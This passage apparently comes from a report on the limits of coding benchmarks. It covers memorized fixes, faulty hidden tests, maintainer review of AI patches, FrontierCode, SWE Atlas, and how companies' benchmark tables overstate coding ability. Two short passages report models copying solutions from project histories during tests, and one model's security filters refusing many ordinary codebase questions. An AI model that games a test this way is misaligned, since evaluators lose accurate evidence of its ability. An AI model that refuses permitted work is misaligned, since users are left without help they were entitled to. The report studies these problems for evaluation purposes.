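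Memory is another possible cause, because the original projects are public and models may have trained on them. Ding and colleagues measured how many 12-token sequences in each generated project also occur in the original. For Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, more than half of the sequences matched on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks, and each model had at least one project with a match of over 97%. No project by GPT-5.6 Sol matched by more than 15%. The overlap hardly affected the Claude models' scores. The difference was largest for Opus 5, whose completion rate was 9.6 percentage points higher on the high-overlap tasks than on the others, and excluding those tasks would lower its overall rate by only about 1.3 points. The measure would miss a model that remembered a project's design but wrote the code differently.

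### What the specification leaves out

Ding and colleagues describe software development as two stages: a person and a language model turn a project's goals into a specification, and then an agent builds the project from it. They test only the second stage. E2E-SWE is therefore closer to an end-to-end task than SWE-bench in that the agent designs the whole project, but further from one in that the agent never has to work out what the user wants. E2E-SWE removes in advance the vagueness that made hidden tests so helpful to agents in Li and colleagues' experiments.

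The agent also has no existing code to explore. Most models did their longest stretch of thinking near the start, after reading the specification. For Claude Fable 5, this stretch typically came in the second turn and on average made up 52% of its reasoning in an attempt. A developer who joins an old project can rarely plan so early, because much of the necessary information is in the code.

The tests measure only the finished project's behavior, and nobody reviews its code. A program written as one huge file can pass even if other people would find it hard to change. In ProgramBench, models tended to put far more of their code in single files and long functions than human developers had.

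Such code matters most during maintenance, when an agent has to build on its own earlier decisions. *Multi-step SWE* (Lin, 2026) tested this with 69 chains of 5 to 15 requests, in which each request starts from the code the agent wrote for the previous ones. The best of nine models solved 18.5% of the chains, and 38 chains went unsolved by all nine. As with the joined tasks in SWE-Nexus, this doesn't prove a special weakness, since an agent that handled each request correctly 85% of the time would finish a chain of ten only about 20% of the time. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for SlopCodeBench, where agents also extend a program in stages, GPT-6 Astra had a strict solve rate of 16.3%, the highest among the leading entries.

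ViBench 2.0 also has agents develop each product through a series of about 14 feature requests, but it grades only the finished product. On the eight products that Catasta has made public, the share of fully working products rose from 3% to 53% over three releases of one model family.

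## What a pass on SWE-bench Verified does and does not show

An agent passes a SWE-bench Verified task when its patch to a real project passes the hidden tests. The agent may have worked out the fix, remembered it from its training data, or written a faulty patch that the tests didn't catch. The score doesn't distinguish between these cases. Researchers have found evidence of all three, and also found tests that reject correct patches.

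### Naming the faulty file without seeing the project

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) gave ten models the name of a project and the text of a reported issue, and asked which file needed to be changed. The models couldn't see the project's code or a list of its files. An answer was correct only if it exactly matched the path of a file that the human fix changed.

OpenAI's o3 did best, naming a correct file for 76% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers then repeated the test on other issues from SWE-bench, on newer issues from the same 12 projects, and on issues from seven popular Python projects outside the benchmark, including NumPy and PyTorch.

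| Source of the issues | Number of issues | Average of ten models (%) | o3 (%) | o3, issues that name no file or import (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 67 | 76 | 70 |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 200 | 64 | 69 | 63 |
| Newer issues, same projects | 217 | 50 | 59 | 50 |
| Seven other projects | 245 | 50 | 55 | 47 |

These figures come from the paper's charts. Its summary gives 53% as the highest result for the other projects, but the chart shows 56% for Claude 4 Opus and 55% for o3. This discrepancy hardly affects the argument, since every model scored at least 12 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than on the other projects.

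A model can get some of these answers right without remembering the benchmark. Many issues include a file path or an import statement, and Grosse's report on the Django username bug named the module. The last column excludes such issues, and the gap remains. A model can also guess a path from knowing generally how a project arranges its files, as an experienced Django developer could. That knowledge is real, but it wouldn't help with a company's private code.

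Newer issues from the same 12 projects help separate these explanations. If the models were just familiar with the projects, they should have done well on these issues, but they did no better than on the outside projects. This suggests that they remembered particular issues and fixes. However, the paper's chart shows 43% to 59% for the newer issues, while its text gives 50% to 68%. If the text is right, the evidence would be weaker.

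The drop may have other causes. Newer issues may be harder to trace to the right file, either because the easy bugs in an old project are already fixed or because developers have moved files since the models were trained. The outside projects may also contain more files to choose from; Liang and colleagues compared project sizes for some of their test sets but not for this one. The screening that produced SWE-bench Verified also favored clear descriptions, but that probably explains little of the drop, since the models did almost as well on the rest of SWE-bench.

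Remembering the right file would not by itself inflate a score much, since an agent can search the project anyway. When Li and colleagues told agents exactly which lines to change, success on bug fixes rose by only 14 points. The experiment does show that an isolated test is useful for diagnosis. In a complete run, an agent that remembers the right file and one that finds it by searching can end with the same patch and score, but removing the project made the difference visible.

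### Remembering the fix

A model's memory of the fix itself would matter more. In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the human fix had changed, then gave the model the issue, the rest of the file and the names of the missing functions. They measured the share of five-token sequences in the model's version that also appeared in the human's. For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on the outside projects.

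A repair usually leaves most of a function unchanged, so a model that had memorized only the faulty version would also show a high overlap. The researchers checked for this by comparing the models' code with both versions. On SWE-bench Verified, the Claude models' code was closer to the repaired version, but only by a few percentage points. On the newer issues, most models' code was closer to the faulty version. Much of the overlap therefore comes from memorization of the project's code in general, and a smaller part seems to come from memorization of the fixes.

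In a third experiment, the models saw only the code just before each changed section, without the issue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed section word for word in 31.6% of the tasks, and o3-mini, the lowest of eight models, did so in 11.7%. This experiment included no comparison with other projects, and some matches may be lucky guesses. According to Brand and Denain, fixes that take under 15 minutes change an average of only five lines.

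OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports more direct evidence from newer models. Researchers had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out what they remembered. GPT-5 had the solutions, so a separate model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce details of some fixes.

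In one published example, the username bug, Gemini 3 Flash was given only the task's ID and produced a patch with the right file, the right line numbers and both changed patterns. Its patterns began with `^` and ended with `\Z`, as in the code that Django merged, whereas Grosse had suggested `\A` and `\Z`. The model also put the merged pattern into its version of the bug report, so it had evidently memorized the fix better than the report. It may have learned the pattern from Django's published code rather than from the benchmark, but in either case it had learned the fix before the test.

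OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks had fixes that models could recall under questioning, and a model that can recall a fix this way may not use it while working as an agent. Nobody has measured how many points contamination adds to a SWE-bench Verified score. Measuring that would require two copies of a model, one trained with the 12 projects' later history and one without it.

### Tests that reject correct patches

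OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and a second team checked every problem they reported. They found material defects in 59.4% of the tasks, which made these extremely difficult or impossible to solve as described:

- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they required a particular way of writing the solution. In a task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the issue never mentions that name. A correct patch that names the function differently fails at once.
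- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning that they checked behavior the issue didn't describe. One pull request in SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three problems with the function `nthroot_mod`. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
- The other 5.1% had various other defects.

The 59.4% defect rate applies to tasks chosen because a strong model had trouble with them, so it can't be generalized to the typical task. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark if none of the other 362 tasks is defective. That is still well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated to be invalid in 2025. They examined 40 of the 85 issues that none of five leading systems could solve, judged 14 invalid, and extrapolated from that sample.

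If all 82 tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. But the top model on Vals AI's leaderboard in September 2026 scored 97.0%, leaving only 15 tasks unsolved. Unless someone has repaired the tests, that model must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It could have guessed some of the unstated requirements from each project's conventions, but an obvious alternative is that it had memorized the solutions.

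OpenAI saw signs of this in its own model, GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new Django setting called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1. An equally capable model without that knowledge would probably have failed, so a model can score higher on a task with defective tests because of what it remembers.

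OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, in which an automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious for closer review. Coding agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

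The DeepSWE benchmark's developers also audited SWE-Bench Pro, but they judged individual attempts instead of tasks. Ding and colleagues report that the hidden tests rejected reasonable solutions in 24.0% of 789 audited attempts, or about 189. Both audits show that the problem is large, but their percentages measure different things. A broken task can still accept some good patches, and one strict test can reject many attempts at the same task.

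### Patches that pass the tests but not review

The developers who decide which changes a project accepts, called maintainers, also require more of a patch than passing the tests. In a March 2026 study, METR, a research organization that tests what AI models can do, asked four active maintainers to review patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks from their own projects. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, and together they covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

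The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models: three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.7 and 4.5), Claude 4 Opus and GPT-5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without knowing which patches came from people. They either accepted each patch or asked for changes and gave a reason.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them years before. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted on 34% of the tasks would get an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, the merge rates were still 24.2 percentage points below the test scores on average (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 34.9 points without it. About half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

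The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject about a third of good patches, whether a person or a model wrote them. The models' adjusted scores may therefore be too high or too low. A reviewer may have recognized some of the human patches. The human patches had also gone through a real review before the projects merged them, while the models' patches were first drafts.

Maintainers rejected some patches for code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others for more serious problems, such as breaking other code or passing every test without fixing the reported problem. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus failed the tests less often but had more patches rejected for quality alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5's code quality was much weaker than that of the Claude models.

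METR made the review more lenient by telling the maintainers not to expect new tests and by deleting leftover debugging files before they saw the patches. One of the two agents that fixed the username bug left three scripts in the project, but under these rules its patch would have looked exactly like the other agent's.

METR warns against reading the result as a fundamental limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor revises the patch in response to the reviewer's objections, as the contributor to Django did. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the quality problems. The study supports the narrower claim that a 60% score on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean an agent could get 60% of such issues fixed and merged without further help.

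METR also estimated that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this is much less certain. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best at their release, and in scikit-learn merge rates appeared to rise faster than test scores. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the size of the gap for current models is unknown.

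The study seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit on one point. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found an acceptable patch for only one issue. If defective tests caused most failures, the maintainers should have found more. But with only 27 issues, the true share with an acceptable patch could plausibly be as high as 19%, and a patch that fails because of an unfair test may also have faults that a maintainer would object to.

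### Which flaws raise scores and which lower them

| Problem | Effect on the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a detail that the issue doesn't mention | lowers it | `get_annotation` in pylint |
| Tests cover more than the issue describes | lowers it | `nthroot_mod` in SymPy |
| The description points to the wrong behavior | lowers it | some SWE-Bench Pro tasks |
| Tests check too little | raises it | patches that passed but didn't fix the problem |
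| The model remembers the fix | raises it | the username patch |
| The agent can look up the fix | raises it | copying from a project's history |

The last problem has affected SWE-Bench Pro. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. This differs from contamination because the agent finds the answer during the test. Benchmark developers can prevent it by removing those records.

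Errors in both directions can partly cancel out. Suppose an agent writes a correct patch for a share t of the tasks, the tests reject a share r of correct patches, and they accept a share a of wrong ones. Then

score = t × (1 − r) + (1 − t) × a

Suppose 60% of a model's patches are correct, and the tests reject 10% of the correct patches and accept 15% of the incorrect ones. The model's score is still exactly 60%, although the tests give the wrong result for 12% of all its patches. A developer comparing average scores would not notice these errors, but one who trained a model on the results would reward some incorrect patches and penalize some correct ones.

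As models improve, they write fewer wrong patches for the tests to accept by mistake, so these errors offset fewer of the correct patches that the tests reject. With the same tests, an agent that writes correct patches for 95% of the tasks would score only about 86%. Overly strict tests therefore did limited harm when the best systems solved a fifth of the benchmark, but they could make progress seem to stall at high scores. OpenAI began its audit after the best published score had risen by only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

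The formula also leaves out memory, because passing a correct patch is not a test error, even if the agent remembered the patch. But such a pass is poor evidence that the agent could fix a similar bug in a project it has never seen. On SWE-bench Verified, unlike on E2E-SWE, the tests come from the same pull request as the fix, so an agent that remembers the fix can reproduce the exact name or setting that the tests check.

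### Grading whether a maintainer would merge the code

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to make the score reflect the maintainer's judgment. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and specified what a patch needed before they would merge it. The first version had 150 tasks from 36 projects. The prompts describe the job briefly, at about a third the length of those in SWE-Bench Pro, and add the project's rules for testing and style.

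Each task has a list of weighted criteria, some of which are blockers, meaning faults that would stop a merge. The score for one attempt is

score = 0 if any blocker fails, and otherwise the weight of the criteria met ÷ the total weight

Ordinary tests check whether the patch works. Other checks address complaints like those of METR's maintainers. The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, which shows that they detect the problem. Limits on the number of files and lines changed catch patches that change too much, and a language model judges readability and style. Another language model can adapt the hidden tests to the names the agent chose, so that a correct patch isn't rejected over a function's name. This would deal with cases like `get_annotation`.

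One published task asks for a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to print every warning in a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. The program behaved correctly, but the patch scored zero because the maintainer had made bypassing the function a blocker. The maintainer's reason was that the two parts of a warning would become separated if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text.

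This test can be defended on the grounds that the prompt asked for the function in every warning and that a competent contributor would see the risk, though a critic could call it overly narrow because it rejects working code for the way it is written. FrontierCode deliberately leaves some requirements unstated because working them out is part of the job it is meant to test. Whether such a requirement is fair then depends on the maintainer's judgment, and maintainers in METR's study rejected nearly a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. Lu and colleagues had the people who wrote the criteria test them against deliberately bad solutions and valid but unusual ones, but don't report a blind comparison of the scores with other maintainers' decisions.

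The newest version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), came out on October 27. Compared with version 1.1, it covers 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the prompt mentions only one place. An agent that fixed only one of Django's two username classes would fail such a criterion.

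| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 (%) | FrontierCode 1.1 (%) | Drop from 1.1 to 2.0 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | 54.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 | 53.3 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6 | 47.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3 | 47.5 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3 | 47.0 | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9 | 50.0 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3 | 43.9 | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7 | 44.2 | 26.5 |

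Claude Opus 5.5's 45.5% on FrontierCode is not a merge rate, because an attempt that clears every blocker can still lose points for style. The share of attempts without a blocking fault must be at least 45.5% and is probably higher. The difference from the 97% on SWE-bench Verified cannot be attributed to stricter grading alone, because FrontierCode tasks are also larger and have shorter descriptions. METR got a cleaner measure of what the tests miss by having maintainers grade the same patches that the tests had graded.

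Models' scores are more spread out on version 2.0 than on version 1.1, but their rankings are similar, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Most of the difference in rankings comes from SWE-2, which fell from third place to sixth. Cognition both makes SWE-2 and runs the benchmark, though the model's fall hardly suggests favoritism. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by about 6 points on both versions, so the extra training helped about as much on the new tasks as on the old ones.

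Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. In 80% of them, the reference solution differs from the patch the project merged, so a model that remembered the merged patch would have less of an advantage than on SWE-bench Verified. Because the tasks are private, outsiders can't audit them as OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI labels its *FrontierCode 1.1* page "Not enough info" and notes that the models ran in different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin.

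Even the main claim about accuracy is unclear. Lu and colleagues say in one place that FrontierCode has an 81% lower rate of false positives (bad patches that pass) than SWE-Bench Pro. In another, they say it has 81% fewer false positives and false negatives (good patches that fail) than other leading benchmarks. A benchmark could achieve the first just by being stricter, but it would then reject more good patches.

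## What AI companies' benchmark tables can support

When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a table of benchmark scores and a sentence or two about how well the model codes. The company can overstate the model's coding ability in those sentences even if every score in the table is accurate.

### Nine benchmarks in three reports

In October 2026, Berndt and colleagues collected the coding benchmarks from the reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, then the newest leading models. They found nine, and neither HumanEval nor SWE-bench Verified was among them. The third column shows the ability each benchmark is meant to measure, and whether its developers stated that ability or the researchers inferred it.

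| Benchmark | Tasks | Target ability | Reports that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 113 | software engineering (stated) | all three |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | command-line use (inferred) | all three |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 150 | coding (inferred) | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 34 | not analyzed | Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon |
| SWE-Atlas, codebase questions | 124 | software engineering (inferred) | GPT-6 Astra |
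| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | software engineering (stated) | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 619 | bug fixing (inferred) | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 1,865 | software development (inferred) | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Vibe Code Bench | 100 | web development (inferred) | Gemini 4 Argon |

The researchers left FrontierSWE out of this analysis because its introductory post contained too little information. One researcher inferred the unstated targets from the task descriptions, and another reader might have labeled them differently.

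Of the other eight, all but Vibe Code Bench report pass rates. In Vibe Code Bench, a program clicks through each finished web application, and the score is the average share of the application's workflows that work.

As Berndt and colleagues point out, such scores don't establish skill in requirements, design, review or maintenance. An agent that receives a finished description never has to find out what the client wants, and a badly designed program can pass the same tests as a well-designed one. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind wouldn't measure these skills either.

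They also stress that they have not shown any of the benchmarks to be invalid. They recorded what each benchmark's developers wrote about its target, scores and tasks, but didn't systematically check how the developers had validated it. A benchmark without a stated target can still measure bug fixing well.

### Two recent announcements

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model "the best model for software engineering to date" and gives scores for six coding tests.

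| Coding test | GPT-6 Astra | Best of the other models listed |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9 | Claude Fable 5.1, 55.8 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 74.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 73.8 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5 | Claude Fable 5, 64.9 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3 | Claude Fable 5, 53.5 |
| Internal database migration tasks | 63.9 | Claude Fable 5.1, 57.8 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 67.0 | Claude Opus 5, 68.1 |

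GPT-6 Astra leads on three of the six benchmarks. Its lead on DeepSWE is 0.3 points, but a score around 74% on 113 tasks has a standard error of about 4 points. Its clearest lead is on OpenAI's own private tasks, where the table has no scores for Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scores show that GPT-6 Astra was among the best models on these tests, but not that it was the best at software engineering.

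Any single row could also mislead. Gemini 3.8 Flash nearly tied for first on DeepSWE but scored 19.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a third of GPT-6 Astra's score.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, has only two rows for agentic coding, FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2. The new model leads on both, scoring 49.1% on FrontierCode and 69.9% on FrontierSWE. FrontierSWE has so few tasks that one or two of them could account for the model's 4.4-point lead over GPT-6 Astra.

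Anthropic also writes that the model has "strong architectural judgment" and that it tests its own work. FrontierCode provides some evidence for the claim about testing, because it checks whether the agent's tests detect the original problem. Neither benchmark reports a separate score for architecture, so the claim about architectural judgment needs other support.

### Three kinds of work in real projects

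*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) falls between small isolated tests and a single score for a whole job. Each of its 284 tasks tests one kind of work, but the agent gets a complete project that it can run, and has to find the relevant code itself. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, had software engineers write new tasks for 18 open-source projects.

The 124 codebase questions resemble those a developer might ask about an unfamiliar project. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion on the task's list, which has 10.5 items on average. One question is why SimpleLogin, an email-forwarding service, sometimes sends replies to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 set up the database, created two contacts with the same reply address, sent four test replies and showed that they reached different users. It failed because it never tried a reply that matched no contact. Gemini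 3.1 Pro only read the code and met a third of the criteria, but both answers count as failures in the pass rate.

In the 90 test-writing tasks, the agent's tests must pass on the working code and fail after the graders break it. A language model then checks whether the tests cover all the required cases. For paperless-ngx, a document manager, the graders replaced a function that processes mail with one that always returns 0. GPT-5.4 had tested a case in which every message was already read, where the correct result is also 0, so its test passed on the broken code.

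The 70 refactoring tasks combine the project's tests with a similar checklist. In one task from k6, a tool for testing how websites handle heavy traffic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but left the old ones it had been told to remove. Raghavendra and colleagues ran eight models in the same minimal harness. They report that each would have passed 60% to 80% of these tasks if only the tests counted, but the best score with the checklist was 38.6%. Both figures describe the same patches, so the difference shows how much unfinished work the tests missed, at least as judged by the model that applied the checklist.

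### Whether the same models lead

In the table below, the SWE-Bench Pro scores for issue resolution come from The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. Most of the scores for questions come from an October 2026 copy of Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*. The test-writing scores come mostly from the November copy of Scale Labs' leaderboard, and the refactoring scores from the June copy, which doesn't include the three newest models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are from the original paper. On SWE-Atlas, each model worked in its own company's harness.

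| Model | SWE-Bench Pro (%) | Questions (%) | Test writing (%) | Refactoring (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.3 | 39.0 | 55.6 | 54.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2 | 57.3 | 49.6 | 46.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6 | 45.4 | 42.6 | 44.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2 | 16.0 | 31.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 63.2 | 62.2 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 60.0 | 67.0 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 59.1 | 50.7 | – |

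The first four models finished in the same order on issue resolution, test writing and refactoring. Claude Fable 5 fell to third on questions, at least partly because its security filters blocked many of them. Scale Labs counted these refusals as failures because they also leave a user without an answer. The model's 39.0% score is therefore a reasonable measure of how useful it was for these questions, but a poor one of how well it understood the code.

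Another comparison uses the same harness, the minimal command-line mini-SWE-agent, for five models with scores on both Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard and SWE-Atlas. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led on issue resolution in SWE-Bench Pro (61.5%) and on answering questions (42.2%) and writing tests (41.5%) in SWE-Atlas. The issue-resolution ranking matched the ranking on each SWE-Atlas task except that Claude Opus 4.6 and Muse Spark, a separate entry from version 1.1, swapped places, giving a rank correlation of 0.9. So when models differ widely in ability, those that lead on issue resolution mostly lead on SWE-Atlas too.

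That does not hold for the newest models. Of the six in OpenAI's table, Claude Fable 5.1 scored lowest on DeepSWE, at 67.4%, but highest on SWE-Atlas test writing, so a buyer who used DeepSWE to choose a model for writing tests would have ranked the best one last. The rank correlation between DeepSWE and SWE-Atlas is 0.14 for questions and −0.54 for test writing. However, six models are too few to show a negative relationship, and their DeepSWE scores lie within seven points of one another.

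Summarizing the project in *SWE Atlas is Complete*, Siegel (2026) writes that "coding ability is not a single capability." Models do fail in different ways on the three kinds of work, but their rankings are similar. Among the six models that Raghavendra and colleagues ran, each in its developer's own harness, the rank correlations were between 0.77 and 0.83, which is compatible with a strong common factor.

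A single score also doesn't show how consistent a model is. GPT-5.4 in Codex solved 43.5% of the SWE-Atlas tasks in an average attempt, but only 29.2% in all three attempts. Scores depend on the harness too, which a company table leaves out if it has only model names at the top. Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher on refactoring in Claude Code (48.6%) than in mini-SWE-agent (38.6%), but higher on test writing in mini-SWE-agent (43.3%) than in Claude Code (38.5%).

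Scale Labs had to change SWE-Atlas's test-writing dataset after models began looking up the original projects' fixes, so older and newer scores may not be fully comparable. The agent never discusses requirements with anyone, and 64% of the refactoring tasks specify the interface that the new code must provide, so part of the design is already decided. The suite covers more of software engineering than issue resolution does, but it still leaves out most of the activities that concern Berndt and colleagues.

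### The meaning gap

Shibaev and colleagues, who found little transfer among tasks in Django, use the term "meaning gap" for the mismatch between what a benchmark measures and the general coding ability that people infer from it. Their example is Alibaba's 2025 model Qwen3-Coder-480B.

Alibaba announced results on eight coding tasks, five of them similar to SWE-bench, and summarized them as "exceptional performance in both coding and agentic tasks." Another company then compared the model's 67% on SWE-bench with GPT-4.1's 54.6% in a blog post and wrote that Chinese models were not just competing but winning. The results were mostly about fixing issues, but Alibaba used them to make a claim about coding in general, and the other company used them to make a claim about Chinese models.

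Shibaev and colleagues call each step understandable on its own. The last step is the weakest because it relies on one model from each country. On Scale Labs' SWE-Bench Pro leaderboard, Qwen3-Coder scored 38.7% and Claude Sonnet 4, another American model of 2025, scored 42.7%. The difference is within the margin of error, but it doesn't support the idea that Qwen3-Coder was ahead. Even a clear lead over every rival on issue fixing would not have shown whether Qwen3-Coder was better at completing or reviewing code.

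### Suites, human studies and open-ended trials

Shibaev and colleagues suggest using single benchmarks only for quick checks during development, such as testing whether a change has made a model worse. For broader claims, they propose three other kinds of evidence.

For research on new training methods and smaller models, they recommend suites of varied tasks, including code completion, editing, finding bugs and answering questions, which would give a profile of scores instead of a single average. They say this is difficult because researchers get little credit for maintaining a benchmark and there is no agreed list of the abilities that make up coding. They suggest grants and conference tracks for maintenance, and sketch a list of abilities that they say is not ready for use.

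For narrow uses, such as adapting a model to a company's private code, the researchers prefer studies in which people judge the work. Maintainers could assess a model's patches for new issues, which can't have been in its training data. The researchers acknowledge that such studies are expensive, that standards vary between projects and that reviewers may reward style over substance.

They favor open-ended trials for leading models, in which a model must handle events that no test designer planned. They cite Project Vend, in which Anthropic had Claude run a small shop. A coding version could be a hackathon that randomly assigns AI assistants to teams and judges both the software and the users' experience. Random assignment would make the comparison fair on average, but differences between the teams could easily outweigh those between the assistants unless many teams took part.

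JetBrains Research's *The Benchmark Meaning Gap*, a shorter account for developers, suggests that they try several models on their own daily tasks. Such trials test the right kind of work, but small ones are unreliable. If one model would solve 75% of a developer's tasks and another 60%, and the results are independent, the weaker model will match or beat the stronger one in about a fifth of 20-task trials.

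Shibaev and colleagues also answer three objections: that good benchmarking costs too much, that researchers should run controlled experiments to understand why methods work, and that reading a model's failures closely reveals more than an average score. They accept the value of controlled experiments and close reading but think that people choosing a model still need numerical comparisons.

The third objection is that benchmarking corrects itself. SWE-bench addressed HumanEval's narrow range of tasks, and LiveCodeBench addressed contamination by adding new puzzles over time. Shibaev and colleagues reply that correction is slow, because SWE-bench was still the most popular test of its kind when they wrote, even though researchers had raised problems with it in 2024. They also expect benchmarks to become less informative once people optimize for them, as Goodhart's law predicts.

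The reports from the fall of 2026 support both sides. All three companies had stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a partial correction that came about two years after the first complaints. But one replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, also turned out to have many broken tasks, and the report on Claude Opus 5.5 still included it. Replacing a flawed benchmark also doesn't address whether a company's claims follow from its scores, as the announcement of GPT-6 Astra shows.

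### An invented table

Suppose a company publishes the following results for its new model, A, and a rival, B. Both models attempted each task once, in the same harness.

| Test | Tasks | Model A solved | Model B solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short functions | 164 | 161 (98.2%) | 159 (97.0%) |
| Issues in real projects, graded by hidden tests | 500 | 390 (78.0%) | 355 (71.0%) |
| Writing tests for real projects | 90 | 40 (44.4%) | 42 (46.7%) |
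| Refactoring real projects | 70 | 29 (41.4%) | 34 (48.6%) |

Model A leads by seven points on issues, and Model B leads by seven points on refactoring. The two leads are not equally good evidence. If p and q are the two models' success rates on n tasks, the standard error of the difference is roughly

√((p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / n)

This comes to 2.7 points for the issues and 8.4 for refactoring. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the one on issues, but it could easily produce the one on refactoring. The formula treats the two sets of results as unrelated, but both models attempted the same tasks, so comparing their results task by task would usually give a more precise answer.

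| Sentence | Does the table support it? | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "A solved more of these 500 issues than B." | yes | none |
| "A is better than B at fixing issues in projects like these." | partly | checks for memorized fixes and faulty tests |
| "B is better than A at refactoring." | no | more tasks or a task-by-task comparison |
| "A will fix 78% of the issues in our private code." | no | a trial on that code, with the company's developers reviewing the patches |
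| "A will fix an issue and write good tests for it 35% of the time." | no | runs in which A does both on the same issue |
| "Training on issues made A better at coding in general." | no | scores on other tasks before and after the training |
| "A is the best model for software engineering." | no | more rivals, and tests of requirements, design, review and maintenance |

The 35% in the fifth sentence is 78.0% multiplied by 44.4%. This calculation assumes that the two results are independent and that the issues and the test-writing tasks are equally hard, although they come from different projects.

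The company could defend a more modest claim: "In this harness, A solved more issues than B, and we found no clear difference between them in test writing or refactoring." A developer who mainly needs issues fixed would have some reason to try A first, but one who mainly needs refactoring would have no good reason to prefer either model.
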